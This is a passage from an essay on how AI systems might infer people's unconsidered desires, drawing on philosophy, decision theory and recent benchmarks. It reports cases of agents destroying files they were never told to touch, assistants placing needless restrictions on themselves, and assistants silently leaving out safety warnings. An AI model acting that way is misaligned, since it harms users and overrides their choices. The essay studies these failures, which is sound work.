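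The fourth limit makes de Font-Reaulx's proposal a requirement. A system may attribute a new desire only if it follows from values and beliefs for which there is already evidence. The test for whether it follows should be the formula, not logical implication. If a woman posts a letter, it is true that she posts it or burns it, but wanting to post it doesn't commit her to wanting it posted or burned. If posting the letter is worth +10 to her, burning it is worth −20, and she thinks each equally likely if one of them happens, the formula gives "posted or burned" a value of −5, so she would rather leave the letter on the table.

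However, the formula gives a nonzero value to almost everything. A scorpion in a house across town might raise the woman's chance of a sting by one in ten million. If a sting is worth −100, that scorpion is worth −0.00001 to her, and it seems silly to list its absence among the things she wants. A system needs a threshold for the size of a value, below which it attributes no desire.

This limit also shares the formula's weakness with things people value for their own sake. A woman may hate the idea of strangers reading her diary after her death, even if she has never considered it, but a system couldn't derive this without evidence that she values privacy for its own sake.

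### Whether the attribution improves prediction

The fifth limit comes from statistics. Bayesian model comparison asks whether the data favour a simpler model or one with an extra part, such as an extra desire. Call the simpler model $M_0$, the richer one $M_1$ and the data $D$. Then

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid D)}{P(M_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid M_1)}{P(D \mid M_0)} \times \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_0)}$$

The last fraction is how plausible the models were beforehand. The one before it, called the Bayes factor, measures how much better the richer model predicted the data. The richer model has an unknown strength of desire $w$, so its prediction is an average over all the strengths it allows:

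$$P(D \mid M_1) = \int P(D \mid w)\,P(w)\,dw$$

Suppose the woman who likes cats can walk to work by either of two equally long streets, and cats usually sit in one of them. According to $M_0$, cats don't affect her choice, so she takes each street with probability 1/2. According to $M_1$, cats do affect it, and the probability that she takes the cats' street could be anything from 0 to 1. Under $M_0$, any particular sequence of choices over five mornings has a probability of 1/32.

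If she took the cats' street every time, $M_1$ gives that sequence a probability of 1/6, and the evidence favours the extra desire by about 5 to 1. If she took it three times out of five, the probability is 1/60, and the evidence favours the simpler model by nearly 2 to 1. The richer model does worse in the second case because it can fit any pattern, so its probability is spread over all of them. The method therefore penalises complexity without a separate rule against it.

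The man driving to work chooses between two routes that both leave the river clean. His choices are equally probable whatever weight he gives the river, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1.

The Bayesian information criterion, a common approximation to the Bayes factor, gives a different answer because it penalizes each extra parameter by an amount that depends on the number of observations. After 20 mornings, the approximate Bayes factor would be about 4.5 to 1 against the river desire. After 1,000 mornings it would be more than 30 to 1 against it, although none of those mornings had anything to do with the river. The approximation assumes that the data bear on every parameter, and here they don't. A system that used it would become steadily more confident that people lack any desire they have had no occasion to show.

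*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler check for language models that infer a user's preferences from examples. The model attempts the user's task, compares its attempt with what the user did, and revises its list of preferences to explain the difference, up to three times per example. It splits compound preferences into parts so that one wrong part doesn't invalidate the rest. It then scores each preference against the user's other examples, from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong confirmation, and drops any preference that averages below 0.25 after two or more examples.

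The check helped a little. On a scale where 0 is a system that knows none of the user's preferences and 100 is one that knows them all, it raised scores by 7.0 points in a small grid world where users collected objects, 1.6 points in writing emails and 5.2 points in summarising articles. The users were simulated, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that a trial with people would be more informative.

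The method assumes that a real preference should show up consistently in similar contexts. This works for a taste for emojis. But suppose the system infers that a user would want no jokes in a letter of condolence, and the user has never written one. Five ordinary work emails give no evidence either way, so the average is 0 and the method drops the preference. The experiments give little idea of how much harm this would do. Each user in the grid world liked one shape and one colour, disliked one of each, and was indifferent to everything else, so a preference that no example supported was quite likely to be false. A designer could let the model mark an example as irrelevant to a preference, and leave such examples out of the average.

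Attributing a desire to someone can also improve predictions of their behaviour even when they don't have that desire. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined being in a state that made him turn on any radio he saw was off. Attributing to him a desire for radios to be on would predict his behaviour very well, but he sees nothing good about turning them on. Predictive success, like stability, is evidence of a desire, but a system that requires either one will miss desires that have not yet been tested.

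### Whether a counterfactual desire counts

In one of Sobel's examples, he has no desire for pineapple, but eating some would be good for him because he would love it. In another, a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but doing so would do her no good because they are incompatible, which she doesn't know. So even a system that could identify people's current desires would not necessarily be able to identify what is good for them.

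Subjectivists hold that a person's good depends on their desires, and many of them look to the desires the person would have if they knew more. On full-information accounts, a person's good depends on what an idealized version of them would want, one who knew everything relevant about their options, including what it would be like to live with each one. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton asked what the idealized person would want their actual self to want. Railton's version avoids the odd result that information is no good to a person because their idealized self already has it. An all-knowing boot buyer has no use for a leaflet about lug depth, but she might want her ignorant self to want one.

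These accounts give weight to a merely counterfactual desire only if the person would have it when fully informed. The buyer's interest in deep lugs matters if it meets that condition, but a desire she would have only after a bribe or a misleading advertisement does not.

Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may be impossible. To compare two lives, the idealized person needs to know each from the inside. If she tries them one after the other, her memories of the first will affect how she experiences the second, so she could never find out, for example, what it is like to grow up in a remote village knowing nothing else. If she forgets each life before starting the next and regains all the memories at the end, it is hard to see why her reaction to them should settle what is good for her.

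Connie Rosati added that knowing a life from the inside may require having the character and outlook of the person living it. Someone who had taken on many such outlooks might no longer be recognisably the person we were asking about, and the original person could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes should matter.

A defender can reply that most questions about unconsidered outcomes require far less than full information. The boot buyer needs only one fact about grip, and learning it won't make her a different person. The objections are stronger when the outcome would transform the person's life, as emigrating or having a child might.

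### Enoch's question

David Enoch's article *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks what reason subjectivists have to prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Sobel summarises its main argument using the example of a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery before relying on it, because the watch tracks a time that doesn't depend on its reading. If the reading determined the time, the watch would always be right and checking the battery would be pointless. Likewise, correcting people's desires makes sense if the desires track some independent fact about what is good for them, but subjectivists deny that there is any such fact.

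Subjectivists could defend using idealized desires by saying that they give more plausible verdicts. Enoch replies that many different theories could be adjusted to give plausible verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour. He thinks subjectivists have a natural reason to use actual desires, which give bad verdicts, but no good reason to use idealized desires, which give better ones. He makes an exception for those who admit that they are revising our ordinary idea of value.

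Sobel answers that information lets a person's desires respond to what an option is really like. Someone testing which ice cream you like best might have you cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order in which you taste them. The tester can do this without an independent view about which flavour should win. Sobel also doubts that subjectivists idealize to get the verdicts they want, because it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

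The ice cream example is a good argument for removing false beliefs and distractions. It doesn't settle how far to go, because the tester only makes sure your palate is clean and doesn't ask what you would like after tasting every food in the world. Enoch has responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivists should idealize people's attitudes, but not in the way most of them suppose.

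What a system should treat as evidence depends on whether informed desires make things good for people or only track what is good for them. If they only track it, the system could also use other evidence of people's good, such as medical facts, and might sometimes give that evidence more weight. If they make things good, medical facts matter only because they affect what a well-informed person would want.

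### Actual desires and genuine attraction

Heathwood would count only actual desires, and only some of those. He distinguishes wanting something in a behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. In one of his cases, you and a friend both long for the last slice of pizza. You say that you couldn't eat another thing, your friend takes the slice, and you would do the same again. In the behavioural sense, you got what you most wanted. But you made a sacrifice, and a theory can't explain that if it implies that you did what was best for you. A system that watched the meal and inferred that you didn't want the pizza would also be wrong.

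Another of Heathwood's cases, taken from Fred Feldman, is about an outcome that someone has never considered. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She thinks about it and wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, although she knows there is no danger. That desire is satisfied. Heathwood compares this with an otherwise identical day on which she never hears the remark. Because the day she hears it contains one more satisfied desire, a simple desire theory implies that her life goes better on that day, which seems wrong.

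The same problem affects latent desires. If every satisfied desire makes a person better off, crediting the woman with separate desires that there be no scorpion in her left slipper, her right slipper and her hat would greatly overstate how good an ordinary evening was for her. A system that scored itself by the number of latent desires it satisfied could raise its score by listing more dangers that don't exist.

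Heathwood thinks a desire theory can easily explain why it would be bad for Lois to be eaten, even if she had never thought about it. Once the dinosaur attacked, she would strongly want it to stop. Similarly, a system designed to serve the woman's good can keep the scorpion out because of the desires she would have during the night, without attributing to her any desire about it beforehand.

But if developers drain the lake and the man never hears about it, he will never form a desire that the system could frustrate. On a theory that counts only actual desires, the loss is bad for him only if he already wants something more general, such as the survival of wild places. Here it matters a great deal whether he already has a latent desire to save the lake or would form one only if he heard about the draining.

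Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, also argues that subjectivists don't need to idealize. An actual-desire theory can handle Sobel's pineapple example if he would want and enjoy the taste while eating it. But Lin rejects subjectivism because nearly all versions of it imply implausible things about the well-being of newborn babies. Lin finds it more likely that several kinds of things are good for people, probably including getting what they want or achieving their goals. A desire could therefore matter without determining what is best for someone.

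Counting future desires creates a difficulty because those desires can depend on what people do now, as Lin discusses in connection with reasons for action. They can also depend on what a system does for people. A system that gave someone a lifetime's supply of Parfit's addictive drug would create a strong desire and satisfy it every morning. Parfit suggested relying on people's preferences about their lives as a whole, and most people don't want to live as addicts. Heathwood would say that the addict isn't genuinely attracted to the injections. But his answer might not work for advertising, since a good campaign can make a customer genuinely attracted to a product she had no use for.

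### Looking for the rational person inside

Economists who study mistakes in decision-making often try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object that this method assumes an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser trapped inside a forgetful, distractible and weak-willed mind. On that assumption, economists could discover what the chooser wants by removing the mind's errors. They think psychology gives no reason to believe that such a chooser exists.

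Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of the counter. He knows how both taste and how they affect his health. Learning that the order affects his choice wouldn't tell him which to take. He may have no preference apart from the order, in which case a system that attributed a "real" preference to him would be making it up.

The best reply to the critique is that correcting a mistake doesn't always require an inner agent. Ben, who wants tuna and picks up anchovies by accident, would put the can back if he read the label. The boot buyer's case is similar if she wants grip and only needs to learn how to get it. The critique is much stronger against a system that claims it can remove every effect of wording and know exactly how much a man would pay for a lake.

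### Doubts about preferences as the target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that even informed preferences are the right target for an AI system. Like de Font-Reaulx, they object that a ranking of options alone leaves out the reasons a system would need to predict people's preferences about new options.

People's values may also fail to rank some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither, without regarding the two as equally good. If someone has never considered such a choice, a system that always tries to infer which option they would prefer may be searching for a preference that doesn't exist.

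If a person changes their mind because they have learned something, a system can try to anticipate what they would want once they knew it. But people also drift, decide to become different, or adapt to hardship. A woman who has spent years in a place where girls can't study may stop wanting an education. Her new preference isn't better informed than her old one, so the system can't decide which to serve by asking which is better informed. Serving whatever she wants at the moment is also risky, because the system may influence what she wants.

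Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would help to negotiate. This avoids having to find one final set of preferences for each person. A defender of preferences can answer that any such standard will require the assistant to pay attention to what people want. An assistant that let a scorpion into the bedroom because its owner had never mentioned scorpions would be a bad one. To do better, it would have to infer that she would object.

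## Acting on an uncertain attribution

An assistant can decide to keep a scorpion out of a bedroom without knowing whether the owner objects to scorpions, by comparing how much each mistake would harm her. Keeping out a scorpion she would have welcomed is a small loss to her, while letting in one she dreads could put her in hospital.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose a robot is laying a garden path, and the shortest route runs through an old apple tree. The owner has never thought about losing the tree. Let $p$ be the probability that she cares about it, and $L$ her loss if she does and the robot cuts it down. Taking the path around the tree involves a smaller loss, $c$. The robot can also ask her, which involves a loss $q$ in time and annoyance. Assume for now that she answers truthfully.

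If the robot cuts the tree down, the expected loss is $pL$. If it goes around, the loss is $c$ whether or not she cares. If it asks, it loses $q$ and then goes around only if she cares, so the expected loss is $q + pc$. The table compares the tree with a patch of nettles, which few people would miss, with $c = 20$ and $q = 1$ for both.

| Option | Expected cost | Apple tree ($p = 0.05$, $L = 1000$) | Nettles ($p = 0.001$, $L = 100$) |
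|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | $pL$ | 50 | 0.1 |
| Leave it alone | $c$ | 20 | 20 |
| Ask | $q + pc$ | 2 | 1.02 |

The robot should ask about the tree, even though it is 95% sure she doesn't care. If it can't reach her, it should go around the tree. It should cut the nettles without asking, because the burden of asking is ten times the expected loss it could prevent.

Leaving something alone is better than going ahead when $p$ is greater than $c/L$, which is 2% for the tree. Asking is worthwhile when $q$ is less than both $p(L-c)$, the expected saving over going ahead, and $(1-p)c$, the expected saving over leaving the thing alone. For the tree, these savings are 49 and 19. One of them approaches zero as the robot becomes certain either way, so asking is most useful when the robot is unsure.

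The calculation treats a desire the owner already has the same as one she would form on finding a stump, since she would be just as upset either way. The robot should still leave some desires out of $p$, such as one she would form only if bribed. Asking can also create a desire, so her answer may differ from the one she would have given a week earlier. If one in five owners who don't care about the tree would say they did because the robot asked, the expected loss from asking would be 1 + 1 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 20 = 5.8, still far less than 20.

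### Unlikely desires with enormous stakes

The formula puts no limit on $L$. Suppose the robot assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a certain pebble mattering so much to the owner that moving it would be a loss of a billion units to her. The expected loss from moving it is 1,000 units, so the robot will leave it alone or ask her. The same goes for the next pebble and every fallen leaf, so desires that hardly anybody has would determine everything the robot does.

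One way to prevent this is to require evidence for $L$ as well as for $p$. People show how much they care about things by what they give up for them. If nobody has ever gone to great trouble to save a pebble, the robot has no basis for setting $L$ to a billion. The robot can also compare the pebble with things the owner is known to value. She would presumably not trade her house for it, so $L$ should be lower than the value of her house.

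The prior can also help if it makes extreme desires rare enough. Suppose one person in 100 would lose 100 units if the pebble disappeared, and each tenfold increase in the loss makes the desire a hundred times rarer. Then $pL$ is 1 for a loss of 100, 0.1 for a loss of 1,000 and 0.01 for a loss of 10,000. If the desire became only five times rarer at each step, $pL$ would double each time and the problem would return.

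Far-fetched desires also come in opposite pairs. The owner might care immensely that the pebble stays, or just as much that somebody moves it. With no evidence for either, these possibilities roughly cancel out. They don't cancel out for the tree, because more people are attached to old trees than hate them.

A limit on the total loss can be used to check the robot's estimates. Suppose the owner would lose at most 100,000 units if everything in the garden were lost, and that the total loss is the sum of the losses for each object. Then the expected losses also total at most 100,000, so no more than 5,000 objects can each have an expected loss of 20 or more. A robot that refuses to touch 50,000 objects must have set $p$ or $L$ too high for most of them.

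None of this justifies one low cap on $L$ for every kind of loss. Some losses are enormous, and a system that capped $L$ at the value of a tree would drive over the pipe and poison the river.

### Terrain the designer never imagined

So far the robot has had no instructions about the tree. Often, though, it will have an objective that somebody wrote without thinking of trees. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating such an objective as evidence about what its designer wants, but only in the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

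In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that followed the function literally would drive straight through. Inverse reward design asks instead which reward functions Alice might really have wanted, given the one she wrote:

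$$P(w \mid \tilde{w}, \tilde{M}) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\phi}}}{\tilde{Z}(w)}\, P(w)$$

Here $\tilde{w}$ is the set of weights Alice wrote down, $\tilde{M}$ is the environment she had in mind, and $w$ is a candidate for the weights she really wants. The list $\tilde{\phi}$ records how much of each feature the robot would meet in that environment if it followed her written weights, so $w \cdot \tilde{\phi}$ measures how good its behaviour would be according to $w$. $\beta$ expresses how skilled a designer we assume Alice to be. The term $\tilde{Z}(w)$ applies the same scoring to all the other reward functions she could have written. Without it, the formula would favour any candidate that gave high scores to everything.

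Alice's environment contains no lava, so the robot would meet none there whatever she wrote. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, as the river did in the example of the man's commute, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change from its prior. Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* says that a reward function that avoids lava is as likely as one that is indifferent to it or one that seeks it out.

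Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add a cautious planner because, as with the car and the river, uncertainty alone would not keep the robot out of the lava. The planner samples weights from the distribution and picks the path with the highest worst-case score across the sample. If some of the sampled weights penalize lava heavily, the robot goes around it.

*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was true even when the robots had no label for lava and could only read 50 numbers from each square, with a different pattern for each terrain. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the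 target.

The method also dealt with conflicting evidence. In another test, two sensors had agreed about every square in training, but now one read lava as grass and the other as the target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor Alice's reward depended on, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

Worst-case planning needs a point of comparison, because rewards have no natural zero. If the robot compares every path with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when very uncertain. In preliminary tests, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results by comparing each path with the average features of the training map, though they expect the best choice to depend on the situation. They also admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will miss good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the robot's uncertainty to be more useful for deciding what to ask the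 designer. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) keeps the cautious planner but updates the robot's estimates in batches.

### Deciding which question to ask

Worst-case planning can also give too much weight to a disaster that would be equally bad whatever the planner did. Minimax regret, the rule that kept the self-driving car on the old road, compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances. In the tests in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), policies chosen this way came much closer to the best achievable result than worst-case policies did.

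Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, use the same idea to choose questions. Their robot has to cross a building full of carpets, boxes and doors to turn off a switch. The user has said it may change some things, such as its own position, and must not change others, such as a priceless vase. She has said nothing about the rest, which the robot treats as forbidden to change until she says otherwise.

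The robot could ask about every one of them, but Zhang and colleagues reject this as unbearably tedious. It first works out which ones matter. If no combination of answers would lead the best plan through a certain door, there is no point in asking about that door. It then chooses one question about at most $k$ of the remaining items, by finding the set $Q$ with the smallest maximum regret:

$$\text{MR}(Q) = \max_{Q',\,C}\,\big[\,u(Q', C) - u(Q, C)\,\big]$$

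where $C$ is the set of things the user would in fact let the robot change, $Q'$ is any other question of the same size, and $u(Q, C)$ is the value of the best permitted plan once the robot has heard the answer to $Q$.

Suppose the route the robot knows to be safe takes ten minutes. Crossing the carpet would take two minutes and moving a box out of the way would take five, but the robot can ask the user about only one of them. It should ask about the carpet, because it would then waste at most five minutes, if the user objects to crossing the carpet but not to moving the box. Asking about the box could waste eight, if the user objects to moving the box but not to crossing the carpet.

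The researchers ran 1,500 trials on a small grid, with ten carpets placed at random in each. Their algorithm always found as good a question as an exhaustive search did, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method, which adds one promising item at a time, was greatest when many carpets mattered and the robot could ask about only a few.

The method uses no probabilities, so a very unlikely desire with enormous stakes gets no special weight. But for the same reason, the robot won't cut the nettles without permission, however confident it is that nobody would miss them. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an answer about one thing reveals nothing about another. They suggest relaxing this assumption where a link is guaranteed, so if all the boxes are alike, the robot need only ask about one.

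Sometimes every route changes something the user hasn't mentioned. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, addresses how to choose questions so that the robot finds a permitted plan, or proves that there isn't one, with as few queries as possible on average. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) adds that the robot can learn from the user's feedback after it has dirtied a rug, or somebody can change the surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug first.

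### Russell's case for deference

Stuart Russell's three principles for safe AI require machines to have this kind of uncertainty. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that AI researchers took a sensible definition of human intelligence, acting to achieve one's own objectives, and wrongly applied it to machines. In his view, machines should instead pursue our objectives, which nobody can write down completely and correctly.

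He accepts that uncertainty makes no difference if nothing can ever resolve it, because the machine can then pursue the average of all the possible objectives. If the garden robot can't reach the owner, it is in this position and only needs to compare $pL$ with $c$. Uncertainty changes the decision when more evidence may arrive, because the robot then has a reason to wait.

The same reasoning explains why an uncertain robot would let someone switch it off. Let $U$ be the value of cutting down the tree compared with going around it. This is +20 if the owner doesn't care and −980 if she does, so on average it is −30. Now suppose she is watching and will stop the robot if she cares. If the robot raises its saw and gives her the chance, it gets +20 with a probability of 95% and 0 otherwise, or 19 on average. In general,

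$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

so a robot can't expect to do worse by leaving the decision to someone who knows the answer. If the robot is already certain, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by letting her decide.

The argument depends on the owner stopping the robot at the right times. If she stopped it at random half the time, raising the saw would be worth −15, and the robot would do better to go around without involving her. Russell notes that researchers have extended the model to people who make mistakes and to people who don't know their own preferences. Outcomes that people haven't considered add another difficulty, because people can stop a machine only if they notice what it is about to do. An owner who is out for the day can't save her tree, and someone who doesn't know that the new road crosses a pipe has no reason to tell the car to stop.

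Russell also expects an uncertain machine to be "minimally invasive", meaning that it helps while avoiding changes whose value it doesn't know. Even if it knew nothing about people's preferences, it would still take actions that gave them more options.

### Paralysis, pestering and the status quo

A machine that avoids every change of unknown value may do very little. This risk is greatest under the worst-case rules, whereas the comparison of expected costs includes $c$ and so allows the robot to cut the nettles. Current assistants have a related problem. *OptionWorld* (2026), a test of six AI systems as long-term personal assistants, classified 1,936 failures. Restrictions that the systems imposed on themselves accounted for 18.9%, and failures to take or adjust an available action for another 21.3%. In one of these failures, the system had information that the user wanted to keep two options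 open and had a week left to ask for clarification, but it never returned to the matter. Some of these failures may have occurred because the system lost track of the task, not because it was too cautious.

Asking more questions would avoid some of the paralysis, but people get tired of answering. A question may be ten times as tiresome in the afternoon as in the morning if it is the fortieth that day. Better planning can't always prevent this fatigue. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. The best way to ask fewer questions is to make them more general. "May I cut down any of the trees?" covers the whole orchard, although the owner may say yes without remembering the one her father planted.

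This kind of caution also favours the status quo, because the formula counts the loss from destroying something the owner values but not the loss from leaving in place something she would like to be rid of. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she would be glad to lose the tree because it shades her kitchen, and that losing it would then be worth 500 to her. Going around the tree now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 70, compared with 50 for cutting it down and still only 2 for asking. A designer can correct the bias by counting both kinds of loss.

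But if the robot can't ask, it shouldn't simply follow these totals. If it leaves the tree standing today, it can still cut it down tomorrow, but it can't put back a tree it has cut down. Waiting means only another day of shade for the owner and some delay to the path. The case for waiting is much weaker if the tree is rotten and a storm is coming.

### Protecting something and pursuing it

Leaving a tree alone because the owner might care about it burdens her very little, but planting another because she might like one could leave her with a tree she has to pay to remove. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a second tree would be worth 100 to her, and that otherwise she would have to pay 50 to get rid of it. Planting it has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. The robot should leave the old tree standing if there is more than a 2% chance that she cares about it, but it should plant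 a new one only if the chance that she would like it is above one in three.

The numbers are invented, but the difference between them is typical. Leaving something alone usually keeps her options open, while providing something uses up her money or space. The system can also usually ask her first and plant a tree later. A system that thinks a woman would enjoy an unfamiliar kind of cat should therefore tell her about it rather than bring one home.

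Protection can also go too far when the threat comes from the person. If the owner picks up a saw herself, a robot that blocks her way because she will probably regret it is being paternalistic: it overrides her choice for her own good. The comparison of possible harms doesn't support this, because it was only about what the robot itself should do. Her decision is also strong evidence that she doesn't want the tree, provided that she knows what she is doing. If she doesn't know that owls are nesting in it, the robot can tell her, which serves the desire she may have and leaves the decision to her. Stopping her by force would be justified only in the sort of case where there is no time to explain, such as when Nora lifts a cup of tea that she doesn't know contains arsenic.

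An assistant can also take decisions away from people by leaving out information. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant remembers a preference and applies it to questions the user never had in mind. The test used 100 everyday scenarios, each with two or three facts that could change the user's decision or protect them. In one, a user with an attached garage asks where to put a generator out of the rain, and needs a warning about carbon monoxide.

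With neutral memories, five models left out at least one crucial fact in 4% to 16% of answers. Adding the note "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the rate for every model, from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78% and 96% of these incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. A user who prefers short answers doesn't necessarily want to risk poisoning. Brevity didn't force these omissions, since the Gemini model once included a warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

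In another version, the models inferred the preference themselves. During an unrelated chat, the user mentioned being anxious and hopeless with numbers, and the models usually saved this as a general trait. Four of the five models then left out crucial facts 5 to 14 percentage points more often. But when Cahyono used the same chat without the remark as the baseline, the increase was clear for only one model, so part of the effect came from simply having had an earlier conversation.

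Twenty of the scenarios involved choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With neutral memories, the models almost never picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With the note about short answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 38% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33%. Telling models to flag omissions mostly produced disclaimers. Having the model list the essential points before it looked at the user's profile worked better, restoring more of the missing facts in four of the five models. A language model wrote the scenarios and only one person reviewed them, so the exact rates may not carry over to real conversations.

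### Requirements that users leave unstated

Other recent tests measure how often AI agents miss what a user would obviously want. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one, the user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The agent must connect the earphones, but should also switch the sound to mono and centre the balance, or each listener will miss part of the audio. In another, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. A reasonable person would not take this to include work that has no backup.

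The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, and on average met 72.7% of the requirements in each task. Agents often failed because they didn't check available information, such as the user's calendar or existing settings. The scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and didn't let the agents ask questions.

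Shopping agents have similar trouble. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 met 88.1% of the requirements visible in the customer's request, but only 69.8% of those it had to take from the customer's profile and 70.9% of those it had to ask about. Almost every model read the profile, so the difficulty was in using it. The average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% when a request had at most one implicit requirement to 27.2% when it had three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect.

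Some of these mistakes are irreversible. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gave four agents harmless programming tasks, and in one example three of them destroyed an old settings file that the user had never told them to touch. The researchers found that listing the permitted changes in the instructions made the test unfair, because the agent then only had to match its actions to the list, whereas real users expect it to work out the limits itself.

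### Preferences that users do not have

Other tests check for the opposite error, in which an assistant that has some facts about a user assumes too much. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. They gave ten models the profiles of ten invented users, each with five style preferences, such as jokes, emojis or a nickname. The models then wrote formal messages on the users' behalf, for instance to a tax official or a bank. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited which messages. For example, bold headings might be fine in a loan application, but using the nickname "Rambo" would not.

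The table gives results for the four largest models, with and without an instruction to apply only the preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied | Unsuitable, with instruction | Suitable, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 12.80% | 84.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 40.68% | 84.84% |
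| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.99% | 87.93% | 14.04% | 84.75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 21.52% | 86.55% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, applied unsuitable ones only 38.49% of the time, but it also missed half of the suitable ones. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models strengthen or weaken all preferences together. With the instruction, however, Gemini 3 Pro applied far fewer unsuitable preferences and missed only slightly more suitable ones, so a system can reduce one error without an equal increase in the other. In all these cases, the models applied preferences that users did have to the wrong setting, rather than inventing new ones.

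Other tests found the same tendency. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep, and the assistant may recommend fast tracks. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems and found that adding memory lowered scores by 26.2% to 61.1% because the assistants brought in irrelevant facts about the user. In *PrefDisco* (2025), 29.0% of attempts to personalise an answer did worse than a generic answer. An assistant can also misjudge people it knows nothing about. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people asking the same question expect objective information more often from an AI than from a person. A model that learned from human conversation may therefore offer reassurance to someone who wants facts.

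The clearest evidence that models fill gaps with assumptions comes from questions that have no answer. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) tested four models by giving them a person's ranking of single items and asking which of two bundles the person would prefer, which such a ranking often doesn't settle. All four nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even when that bundle contained nothing else and the other had 20 items. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. When "there is not enough information to decide" was added as a possible answer in another task, Gemini 2.5 Pro became better at recognising unanswerable questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose that answer even when the information was sufficient.

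### Agents that can ask

An agent that can ask its user may avoid both errors if it recognises when it needs to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One database task, for example, was to count "quick pit stops", but the task did not define "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the missing details.

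On the database tasks, models succeeded 86% to 91% of the time when they had all the details. When they had to ask for missing details, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 39.3% of the time. It obtained 61.2% of the missing details, and 54.3% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.3-Codex asked equally relevant questions but obtained only 14.0% of the details and succeeded 5.3% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained nearly as many details as Claude, but only 35.6% of its questions were relevant.

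Trinh and colleagues score an agent by the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of details it obtains and the share of its questions that are relevant. This penalises both asking too little and asking too many irrelevant questions. An agent that obtained 80% of the details by asking 50 questions, of which 8% were relevant, would score only 14.5%. When they trained a smaller model to raise this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other. *CLEAT* (2026) also trained an agent to ask questions. The agent did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of vague and clear instructions combined.

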